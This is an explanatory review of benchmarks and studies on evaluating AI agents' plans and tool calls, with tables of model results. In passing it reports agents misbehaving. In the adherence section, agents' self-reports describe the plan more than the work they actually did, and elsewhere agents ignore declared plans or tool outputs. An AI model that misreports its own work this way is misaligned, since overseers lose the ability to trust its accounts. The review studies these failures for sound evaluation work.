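The cases come from existing benchmarks and from real use of an online agent platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made many of them harder by adding subtasks and tools. Two of the three annotators then reviewed every whole-plan case. The average whole-plan case takes about 12 steps.

Plan Correctness is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a plan is sound, executable and meets every goal. Plan Grade adds partial credit on six levels. For whole plans, they are:

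- **1.0:** the plan solves the task.
- **0.8:** it has one minor, non-critical error.
- **0.6:** the main sequence is right, but one key part is missing or wrong.
- **0.4:** some steps are right, but the sequence doesn't work.
- **0.2:** perhaps one simple step is right.
- **0:** nothing in the plan is useful.

On this scale, the refund plan without a currency conversion would probably earn 0.6 and still count as incorrect. Average grades can look generous because incorrect plans earn partial credit. GPT-4o averaged 0.62 for whole plans, but only 19.5% of its plans were correct. *PlanningBench* (2026), another test of planning, also reports partial credit but ranks models by complete successes.

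The judge also marks six types of error, and one plan can have several. The last two columns show how often each type appeared in whole plans:

| Code | Error | Example in the refund task | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Misunderstands the goal | Plans an exchange | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| E2 | Leaves out part of the task, or stops early | Omits the email | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| E3 | Breaks a constraint | Refunds a different card | 16.4% | 43.7% |
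| E4 | Has a logic error | Refunds before converting | 6.3% | 36.4% |
| E5 | Misuses a tool | Gives `convert_currency` an order number | 2.3% | 15.2% |
| E6 | Invents a tool or fact | Calls a tool that doesn't exist | 3.8% | 9.3% |

The judge receives a reference plan and instructions to accept other plans that work. It agreed with human annotators on 92.2% of 720 verdicts, compared with 80.8% without the reference. Among correct plans, it agreed with the annotators on 98.1% of those that followed the reference and 92.6% of those that differed from it.

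### Results for twelve models

All figures in this table are percentages. The final column gives refusal rates for tasks with contradictory constraints, missing information, missing tools and missing images, in that order.

| Model | Whole plans correct | Next steps correct | Used the substitute for a broken tool | Refused unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 80 / 40 / 75 / 89 |
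| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 65 / 43 / 65 / 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 72 / 19 / 16 / 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 77 / 65 / 75 / 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 66.6 | 44.3 | 74 / 56 / 72 / 36 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 22.5 | 59.9 | 68.7 | 76 / 31 / 29 / 84 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.8 | 60.2 | 77.7 | 72 / 11 / 7 / 64 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 42.3 | 78 / 39 / 30 / 64 |
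| InternVL3.5-241B | 18.1 | 59.2 | 74.7 | 75 / 39 / 38 / 38 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 16.2 | 49.7 | 57.0 | 60 / 6 / 10 / 20 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 10.7 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 61 / 10 / 2 / 44 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 69 / 35 / 18 / 50 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between types of case are more useful now than the rates themselves.

Every model did better step by step, but the two columns cover different tasks. Sun and colleagues therefore compared whole plans with single next steps on the same 300 tasks. GPT-4o scored 27.7% on whole plans and 73.7% on next steps. The gap averaged 34 percentage points across the 12 models, but it was only 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of test, with a correlation of 0.93.

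Some of the gap comes from the number of chances to go wrong. GPT-4o's score fell to 59.0% when it had to write two steps ahead and to 40.0% at three steps, which is what we would expect if each step independently had a 73.7% chance of being right. Long plans also hurt GPT-4o much more than GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 36.1% on plans of at most five steps and 3.8% on plans of more than 20, while GPT-5 went from 77.8% to 75.0%.

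The judge also applies a different rule for each score, marking a next step wrong if it might fail but passing a whole plan if it would solve the task. In the step-by-step cases, the model continues a run that has gone well so far, so a high score there doesn't show that it could have produced the earlier steps or recovered from its own mistakes.

Reviewing a draft improved whole plans but often made single steps worse. When InternVL3.5-241B reviewed its whole plans against the six error types, the share of correct plans rose from 22.0% to 51.3%. A general request to look for problems raised it only to 28.7%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the plans against the error types, the share reached 60.0%. When InternVL3.5-241B used the error types to review its next steps, its score fell from 79.3% to 72.0%, because extra reflection can lead a model to abandon a good action.

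To test how economically models plan, Sun and colleagues took tasks that five leading models had all solved, gave every tool a price, and added cheap combined tools and overpriced ones. Gemini 3 Pro's plans cost the least, averaging 12.5, and 91.2% were right, compared with an average cost of 15.4 and 82.5% right for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Irrelevant tools, broken tools and impossible tasks

Irrelevant tools did the most harm when strong models wrote whole plans. GPT-5's score fell by 22 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 79.3% to 67.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.2% to 69.9%. Weak models lost less, but few of their plans were correct to begin with. On next steps, GPT-5 lost 6.7 points and no other model lost more than 3.7.

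The scoring rule exaggerates this harm. The judge must fail any plan that calls an added tool, even if the call is a harmless lookup. In the refund task, a working plan would fail if it also checked the delivery status, although the check only makes the plan less efficient. GPT-5 called added tools 115 times in 750 whole plans, so the rule can account for at most about 15 of the 22 points GPT-5 lost. The longer tool list apparently made its plans worse in other ways too.

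When a tool broke, most models switched to the substitute. GPT-4o did so in only 42.3% of cases, but in another 46.3% it chose a different tool that the judge also considered reasonable, for a total of 88.6% good responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's total was lower, at 72.6%, because it called the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases. These figures cover one decision after one announced failure, and the agent does not have to continue the task from the result.

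In the unsolvable cases, models noticed explicit contradictions more reliably than missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a message to an email address mentioned "during our phone call this morning". The agent should refuse or ask for the address, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 19% of such tasks. Gemini 3 Pro refused only 16% of tasks with a missing image, and in the rest it planned as if it could see the image. A model that refused everything would score 100% on these cases, so evaluators should consider refusal rates together with scores on solvable tasks.

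### Whether better plans lead to better results

Sun and colleagues also ran plans with real tool calls, on 200 ToolSandbox tasks and 200 τ²-bench tasks. Each of three models worked without a plan, with its own first plan, and with a revised version of that plan. To guide the revision, Gemini 3 Pro graded the first plan, marked its error types and explained what was wrong. The model that wrote the plan then rewrote it once.

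The ToolSandbox scores are average milestone similarity out of 100, and the τ²-bench scores are average reward from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Model | Plans judged correct, before and after revision | Result with no plan | Result with first plan | Result with revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
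| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The revised plan beat the first plan in all six comparisons. The model, tools and settings stayed the same, so the revision is the likely cause of the better results. This is good evidence that changing a plan can change what an agent achieves.

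The experiment is weaker evidence that the plan score predicts success. The critic could see the hidden solution, which was the milestones in ToolSandbox and a valid sequence of actions in τ²-bench. Its instructions forbade it to reveal the solution, but a remark that a plan lacks a prerequisite is still more useful when the critic has seen the solution. No comparison group used a critic without that access, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the error types from the benefit of seeing the solution. The same protocol also supplied the criticism and the scores for the revised plans, which favours plans that answer the judge's objections.

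Execution also improved much less than plan scores did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the share of plans judged correct nearly doubled, but average reward rose by only 0.07. Across models, better first plans did not always go with better results. On ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B's share of correct plans was 14 points higher than GPT-4o's, but their execution scores were almost the same.

Averages like these can't show whether the tasks with good plans were the ones that succeeded. To find out, an evaluator would score each plan, run it several times, and compare the success rates of good and bad plans on tasks of similar difficulty. The evaluator would also need to check that the agent carried out the plan, because an agent can write a sound plan and then ignore it.

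## Testing whether the agent follows its plan

If an agent ignores its plan, the plan's quality has no effect on what the agent does. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared plan scores with results in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A model judge rated each plan from 0 to 3. In 20 comparisons across models, planning methods and repeat runs, the correlation between rating and success was never above 0.18. The plans that DeepSeek-V4 wrote before an ordinary ReAct run averaged 2.84, yet the model completed only 48% of the tasks. Most average ratings were near the maximum, which leaves little room for a correlation but also means the ratings could hardly predict which runs would fail.

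Many of these agents didn't carry out their plans. A program checked whether each run completed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, 42% to 68% of runs passed, depending on the model. On the other three benchmarks, 12% to 45% did. In ALFWorld, the pass rate was 36% to 50% for plans of four or five steps and 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven. These rates are rough, because the program agreed only modestly with two human annotators (κ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators' agreement with each other was barely higher, at 0.35.

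### Adherence and influence

Adherence means that the agent's actions match the steps of its plan. Influence means that a different plan would have led to different actions. An evaluator can measure adherence in a single run, but measuring influence takes runs with different plans.

Suppose the refund agent plans Path 1 and makes its five calls in order. Its adherence is perfect, but if it makes the same five calls with no plan, and again with a plan to search the customer's account, the plan has no influence. A plan can also influence an agent that doesn't fully follow it. For example, the agent may remember to send the email because it is in the plan, even though it skips or reorders other steps.

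Evaluators should measure adherence from the tool calls, because an agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further the work diverged from the plan, the more the reports resembled the plan rather than the work.

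### Scoring adherence in coding agents

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, with four models. Its standard plan has four phases: read the code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. A program assigns each action to a phase and computes three scores:

- **Phase compliance (PPC)** is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
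- **Order compliance (POC)** is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Phase fidelity (PPF)** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or observed. It falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

An agent that reproduces the bug before reading the code, then patches and validates, scores 1, 3/4 and 1, for a PC of 0.91. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits scores 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for a PC of 0.63. A skipped phase lowers two of the three scores, so omissions reduce PC more than changes of order do. PC needs no model judge, unlike the Plan Adherence score in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025).

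For two models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed it slightly more closely, though the difference could be chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, so a simple correlation between adherence and success mixes the effect of following the plan with the difficulty of the task.

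To separate them, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues changed the plan and reran the same 497 tasks. Without a plan, all four models solved fewer tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved far fewer, even though it had followed the plan least. Devstral-small, which had nearly always gone through the four phases in order, solved only slightly fewer because it mostly follows that order without instructions.

Deleting one phase from the plan often did more harm than deleting the whole plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, solved far fewer tasks when the plan omitted validation. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because the model produced malformed tool calls on 349 tasks when the plan omitted the reproduction test, so its lower score partly reflects formatting errors.

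### Two plans that differ in one priority

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, measured the plan's influence more directly. They chose 160 tasks in which the agent had two useful things to look up and could do so in either order. For each task, they prepared two plans that were identical except for which lookup came first. In a travel task, for example, one plan put Paris hotel ratings first and the other put prices first. In a third condition, the agent had no plan.

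The tasks came from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench and from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking applications. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, ran each task with two wordings of the plans. Each plan ran twice and the no-plan condition once per wording, for a total of 3,200 runs. A run ended when the agent looked up A or B or met another stopping rule, such as a limit of ten responses.

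Let p(A | condition) be the probability that the run ends with a lookup of A alone. Three differences describe the plan's influence:

- D = p(A | plan A) − p(A | plan B), the effect of switching plans
- R = p(A | plan A) − p(A | no plan), the effect of having plan A instead of none
- G = p(A | no plan) − p(A | plan B), the gap between the agent's default and its behaviour under plan B

Adding and subtracting p(A | no plan) in the definition of D gives

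D = [p(A | plan A) − p(A | no plan)] + [p(A | no plan) − p(A | plan B)] = R + G

On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.89% of runs under plan A, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% under plan B. So R is 5.99 percentage points, G is 84.64, and D is their sum, 90.63.

| Tasks and model | A under plan A (%) | A with no plan (%) | A under plan B (%) | D | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.89 | 84.90 | 0.26 | 90.63 | 5.99 | 84.64 |
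| Retail, GPT-5.4 mini | 81.25 | 75.52 | 4.43 | 76.82 | 5.73 | 71.09 |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.11 | 89.29 | 0.00 | 99.11 | 9.82 | 89.29 |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 95.54 | 71.43 | 2.68 | 92.86 | 24.11 | 68.75 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.42 | 66.67 | 18.06 | 67.36 | 18.75 | 48.61 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 87.50 | 66.67 | 18.75 | 68.75 | 20.83 | 47.92 |

Luna chose A in 84.90% of runs without a plan, so plan A could have added at most 15.10 points. An evaluator who only removed plan A would have seen a change of six points and might have concluded that Luna pays little attention to plans. Removing plan B would have suggested the opposite, because Luna chose B in 94.01% of runs with that plan and 2.60% without one. Li, Ning and Kong use the term "default trap" for the risk that a plan appears to have no influence because it matches the agent's habits.

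Only the size of D is evidence, because the equation holds for any three probabilities. D is too large to be explained by chance. When Luna ran a retail task twice with the same plan, the outcomes differed only about 5% of the time.

The averages hide tasks where the plan did not affect what the agent did. In the Paris example, Luna looked up prices in all five runs with one of the two wordings. It followed the prices-first plan perfectly, but the plan did not influence that choice.

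### Reversing the list

The default can even depend on the order of a list. The researchers added a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and did a further 2,160 runs on 40 retail and airline tasks. In these runs, A was the first order or reservation in the customer's account and B was the last. The researchers reversed the list and changed nothing else.

With no plan, Luna's share of A on the retail tasks fell from 96.7% to zero. Across the three models and two domains, the share of A fell by 63.3 to 98.3 points. But switching plans had almost the same effect in either order, with D between 96.7 and 100 points. For Luna on the retail tasks, R rose from 3.3 points to 100, so the same removal test would show almost no influence or complete influence, depending on how the shop sorts its orders.

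### Control of the first lookup and success on the task

The same three models then ran 40 tasks to the end, three times per condition, for 1,080 runs in total. On the retail and airline tasks, D for the first lookup was 82 to 100 points, but success rates barely changed. Luna completed 80.0% of the retail tasks with no plan, 77.8% with plan A and 75.6% with plan B. The 95% intervals for all 12 comparisons between a plan and no plan in these two domains included zero.

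The AgentDojo results varied more. Gemini's completion rate fell from 100% without a plan to 86.1% with plan A and 80.6% with plan B, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 75.0% to 83.3% with either plan. These figures come from only 12 tasks.

The lack of a clear gain is not very surprising, because the researchers had selected tasks where either lookup could come first, so the order should rarely decide the outcome. The samples are also too small to rule out a useful benefit or a real harm. On the airline tasks, Gemini used about 50% more tokens with either plan.

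In a separate test with 3,240 runs, a single sentence stating what to look up first gave a D of 87 to 100 points on retail and airline tasks, about as much as the full plan. The large D values in the main experiment therefore show that these agents obey a stated priority, but not that they can use a plan of many steps.

The agents also didn't write the plans. Other model calls drafted them, and the agents received them as instructions from the application's developer, which they may follow more readily than their own notes. They could also follow them less readily. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of models' written reasoning, found that sentences inserted from outside changed behaviour less than alternatives the model generated itself. To test an agent's own plans, an evaluator could have it draft many plans for one task and compare the runs from plans with different priorities. The task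 selection was also narrow, with only 2 of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and 4 of its 40 workspace tasks qualifying.

### How long a plan keeps its effect

Li, Ning and Kong kept the plan visible to the agent throughout each run and mostly measured the first lookup. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested whether a plan still matters several steps later. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks and had it write a plan after its first action. They then replayed each run with the same actions and observations, but deleted the request for a plan and the model's answer.

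At each step they compared the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes before it writes its next output:

contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan)

The contrast is 0 if the two states point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. It fell similarly in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.382 to 0.068.

This doesn't prove that the model forgot its plan. The plan shaped the actions and thoughts in the replayed history, so some of its content remains there after the plan itself is gone. The two histories also differ in length. The pattern isn't universal, since the contrast grew over the run in a small test with Qwen3-32B. A change in hidden states also doesn't necessarily change what the agent does.

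A second experiment measured success when the harness shortened the history, as it must in long runs. Each condition had 150 runs:

| What the model could still read | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan did not make up for the lost observations and tool results. Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they give no margins of error, but the drop from the full history is large.

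Reminding agents of their plan helped more in coding than in ALFWorld. When Liu, Dehghan and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, all four models solved more coding tasks. When Mehta and Datta reinserted the plan in ALFWorld, the number of tasks solved changed by at most one out of 30. This may be because the coding plan was a general procedure that applied to every bug, while the ALFWorld plans named particular objects and places, but neither study tested this explanation.

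### When an agent should depart from its plan

Perfect adherence is a bad target when the plan is wrong. Each of the four coding models consistently solved between 4 and 16 bugs only without the standard plan. On those bugs, the plan led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to satisfy the test, so it was better to skip that step.

The benefit of revising a plan varies by task. Oota and colleagues compared a harness that enforced a fixed plan with one that let the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. Revision raised success for all three models in ALFWorld; Qwen3.6-35B, for example, rose from 55% to 66%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, revision lowered success for two of the three models, including Qwen3.6-35B, which fell from 30% to 24%.

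A plan can also become outdated when the goal changes. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed agents that built browser games over hours and about a thousand model calls. On the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its first plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all the sampled actions still served the task. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent wrote the plan. In such cases, the evaluator should compare the actions with the latest approved goal.

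Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a mathematical model of the choice, though no tests on real agents. An agent should repair a plan when the damage is small, replace it when the damage is large, and abandon the goal when even a new plan isn't worth its cost. The damage depends on how the steps are linked. If one of n steps fails at random, the average number of steps to recheck is

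1 + (number of pairs in which one step depends on the other) / n

Each call in the refund task's Path 1 depends, directly or indirectly, on every earlier call. That makes 10 dependent pairs, so one failure puts an average of three of the five steps in doubt, including the failed one. This is the worst case, because a substitute for the failed call can allow the later steps to continue, as the lookups in Path 2 do if `get_payment` fails.

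The model also includes a penalty for changing a plan that other people rely on. The customer is unlikely to care which lookup finds the charge, so the agent can change that step freely. But if she has agreed to a refund to her original card, the agent should not switch to another card without asking her, even if the new plan is shorter.

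## Scoring the choice of tools

At each step of its run, the refund agent chooses a tool, which involves several decisions. A single score for "correct tool use" would mix these decisions together, although each kind of mistake needs a different fix.

| Decision | A mistake in the refund task |
|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The agent quotes an amount in euros without converting it |
| Which tool to call | It calls `get_order_status` to find the charge |
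| When to call it | It sends the email before it issues the refund |
| What arguments to give | It looks up order 1024 instead of 1042 |
| Whether to use the result | The conversion returns €108, but the agent refunds €120 |

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) divides failures in a similar way. It tested seven models on 15,456 cases that disturbed the tools' interfaces, the user's request, the tools' output or the runtime environment. Disturbed output reduced performance the most, so an evaluation that scored only the choice of tool would have missed the main weakness.

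The scores are easiest to interpret if each covers only the runs in which the agent got the earlier decisions right. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks that need a tool, calls the right one in 80 and gives it the right arguments in 60 of those. Its score for arguments is 60/80, or 75%, which leaves out the 20 tasks in which it didn't call the right tool.

### Comparing a run with a reference path

The simplest way to score the choice and order of tools is to compare the run with a reference path. Evaluators use three pass-or-fail tests:

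- **Exact match:** the run contains the reference calls in the reference order and nothing else.
- **In-order match:** the run contains all the reference calls in the reference order, possibly with other calls in between.
- **Any-order match:** the run contains all the reference calls in any order, possibly with others.

Three further measures give partial credit:

precision = shared calls / calls in the run

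recall = shared calls / calls in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the agent makes extra calls, and recall falls when it omits calls that are in the reference. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The table shows scores for four refund runs, measured against the five-call Path 1.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall | F1 |
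|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path 1 plus `get_order_status` | No | Yes | Yes | 5/6 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Path 1 with the email before the refund | No | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path 2 | No | No | No | 4/6 | 4/5 | 0.73 |

In the second run, the agent checked the delivery status for no reason, which slightly lowers its precision. In the third, it invented a refund number, emailed the customer and only then refunded her. This broke the shop's rule, but the run's F1 is perfect because precision and recall ignore order. The last run is valid but gets the lowest score, as Path 2 did when it was scored as a plan with F1.

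Scoring each run against the closest path in the solution set also fixes the problem here. Path 2 becomes an exact match, while the run with the unnecessary status check still scores 0.91.

An evaluator must compare the agent's calls with one path at a time, because redundant calls can count as correct against a pooled list of every tool in the solution set. Suppose an agent finds the charge with `get_payment` and then finds it again through the customer's account, making seven calls in all. Its precision would be 1 against the pooled list, but against Path 2, the closer of the two paths, its precision is 6/7 and its F1 is 0.92.

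When many tools overlap, a program can find the substitutes. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow as a series of abstract steps, each with a pool of compatible tools. A search then tries the tools in each pool and keeps the combinations in which earlier steps supply the inputs that later steps need. The search was built to produce training data, but it could also fill a solution set. However, it would find only alternatives with the same steps. A search based on Path 1, which has one step for finding the charge, would miss Path 2, which has two.

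### Correct tools that are still a bad choice

A tool can return the right information and still be inappropriate. Both refund paths find the charge, but a tool that lists transactions would normally also show the customer's other purchases. `get_payment` returns just one payment. If the shop wants its agent to read no more personal data than it needs, Path 2 is acceptable only when `get_payment` is unavailable. Cost can also make a tool inappropriate, for example if the agent pays for an exchange-rate service when a free one gives the same rate.

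Precision can't represent these differences because it counts all extra calls equally. A needless status check and a second refund lower it by the same amount, but the second refund costs the shop €108. An evaluator can label each tool in advance with its price, the records it changes and the data it exposes, and then report each run's cost relative to the cheapest valid path, the number of unnecessary changes, and any data the agent read without needing it. It's best to keep these figures separate, because averaging them could hide one harmful change among several cheap lookups.

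### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks calls

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to check calls without running them. A program parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a breakdown of code into its parts, and compares the parts with an answer key, so spacing and the order of named arguments don't matter. As *UniACE* (2026) restates the rules, the function name must match exactly, and a call fails if its arguments aren't in the answer key. In tasks with several turns, the checker also compares the state of a simulated system with the expected state.

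The current version, BFCL v4, covers much more than single calls. According to EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*, the documentation of a separate program that runs the test, the overall score has five parts:

| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Web search and memory | 40% |
| Tasks with several turns | 30% |
| Single-turn calls, original set | 10% |
| Single-turn calls, "live" set | 10% |
| Avoiding needless calls | 10% |

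Some multi-turn tasks withhold a function or a necessary detail to test whether the agent notices. In the tests for needless calls, none of the available tools fits the request, so the model should call nothing. These tests make up only a tenth of the overall score, so a developer who cares about needless calls should look at their results separately.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compared three models trained on different data and found that they failed these tests with 17, 11 and 6 needless calls in 240 cases. For example, when asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas, a model called a tool named `lawsuit_search`. In each case, the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request. The ranking changed on tasks that required several calls at once, where the model with 11 needless calls made the wrong number of calls, usually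 too few, in 36% of tasks, compared with 10% and 5.5% for the other two.

Matching against an answer key also rejects some correct work. *Switchcraft* (2026) lists correct calls with nested arguments that the syntax-tree checker marks as wrong. *Forethought* (2026) reports that multi-turn scoring penalises runs that reach the same state by another valid path or do setup the reference leaves out. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from BFCL v4 and three other benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%), which included wrongly passed runs as well as wrongly failed ones.

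The last two reviews may not be independent evidence, since both describe three expert annotators and about 89 hours of work. *Forethought* also used its review to correct the scores of the developers' own system, and no outsider has audited the corrected labels. The kinds of error the reviews describe are still plausible, because a checker that uses one reference path would reject Path 2 in the same way.

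### TRAJECT-Bench: direct and indirect requests

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out which tools a request needs. It contains 5,670 requests and 1,228 working tools from public services in ten fields, including travel, finance and music. Some requests need a set of independent calls, while others need a chain in which each call uses the result of the one before, such as finding a city's hotels and then looking up one of them.

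Each set of independent calls comes with two versions of the request. The simple version states what the user wants and gives the key details, while the hard version only implies them. A simple request to sort hotels by review score might become a request for hotels "with good record" in the hard version.

The main measures are exact match and inclusion. Exact match here compares only the names of the tools, and inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the model called. A separate measure scores the arguments, and a model judge compares the final answer with the reference answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

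| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Correct answer, hard | Exact match, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6 | 44.5 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 49.8 | 80.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81.5 | 32.1 | 66.6 | 44.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 | 15.5 | 58.9 | 38.0 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6 | 13.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 58.3 |

Indirect wording hurt every model far more than having to chain calls did. The models usually found more than half of the tools for a hard request but rarely all of them. Claude 4's argument score fell only from 83.9% to 79.4%, so most of its new errors were in the choice of tools. The argument score evidently doesn't include missing tools as errors, because it is higher than the model's inclusion score of 66.8%.

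Some of the drop probably comes from the scoring. A hint like "good record" can be read in more than one way, but exact match accepts only the tools in the reference path. GPT-5 mini gave the right answer to 38.0% of the hard requests but matched the tools exactly on only 15.5%, so it must have solved many of them with a different set of tools or from memory. He and colleagues reduced this problem by removing tools that do the same job. This makes the reference path fairer, but it also leaves less overlap between tools than most real tool lists have.

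They also tested a common way of handling long tool lists, in which a search program selects 20 tools that resemble the request. For simple requests about a known field, this worked about as well as showing the model all of that field's tools. For hard requests, the search found fewer than 60% of the necessary tools, and Claude 4's exact match fell from 44.5% to about 3%. When the model worked in a ReAct loop and the program searched again before each step, exact match rose to 47.2%. Because an agent can't choose a tool that the search didn't return, an evaluator should record which tools it did return.

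In the failed runs, He and colleagues found that some models confused similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music. Others chose a tool from its description without checking whether they could supply its parameters. Some made redundant calls, including one that fetched every airport code in the world to answer a question about Zurich.

### ToolFailBench: calling a tool and believing it

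A model may skip a tool or ignore its result if it already learned an answer in training. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each task, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model probably learned, such as a different price for a well-known stock, so the final answer shows whether the model used the tool's value. In another 250 tasks, the same tools are available, but the model should answer without them.

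In each run, the model first decides whether to call a tool. If it calls one, the harness returns the prepared value, and the model must write its answer without further calls. A program and two model judges each label the run, and the majority label is used. The first four columns below add up to 100% of the tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the tasks that don't.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Invented extra details | Called a tool needlessly |
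|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok 4.3 had the best score of the 19 models in the main comparison. Most models' main problem was failing to call the tool at all, and once they called it, they nearly always used the result. To measure how often a model ignores the result, the evaluator should divide by the number of runs in which it called the tool. Grok 4.3 ignored the result in 1.7% of all tasks that needed a tool, or about 2% of those in which it called one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures are 30.4% and 38%.

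Soni calls the behaviour of the Llama models "Always-Call", but Llama-3.1-70B made a valid call in about 76% of the tasks that needed a tool and 78% of those that didn't, so whether it called a tool had almost nothing to do with whether it needed one. Some of its missing calls may have been attempts with invalid formatting, which would make it closer to a model that always calls. Qwen2.5-72B is similar in size but never made a needless call, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

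How often models ignored results also depended on the subject. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate measured by the rule-based program was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. This may be because models have stronger expectations about share prices than about security flaws. The program can also count a paraphrase as an ignored result, and the average rate of correct tool use was about four points higher when the judges' votes were included.

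ToolFailBench rewards complete trust in the tool. That suits its tasks, where the tool is always right by design, but tools in real use can also return wrong values. A model that accepted every tool output would do well on ToolFailBench but badly when a tool returned nonsense without an error message, as can happen in PlanBench-XL.

### PlanBench-XL: searching among 1,665 tools

In PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues gave agents 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools. Each task takes at least five different tool calls, and a typical run lasts about 25 turns. The agent can't see the whole library, so it has to search by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both. Each search returns up to 30 tools, which the agent can call at any later point in the run.

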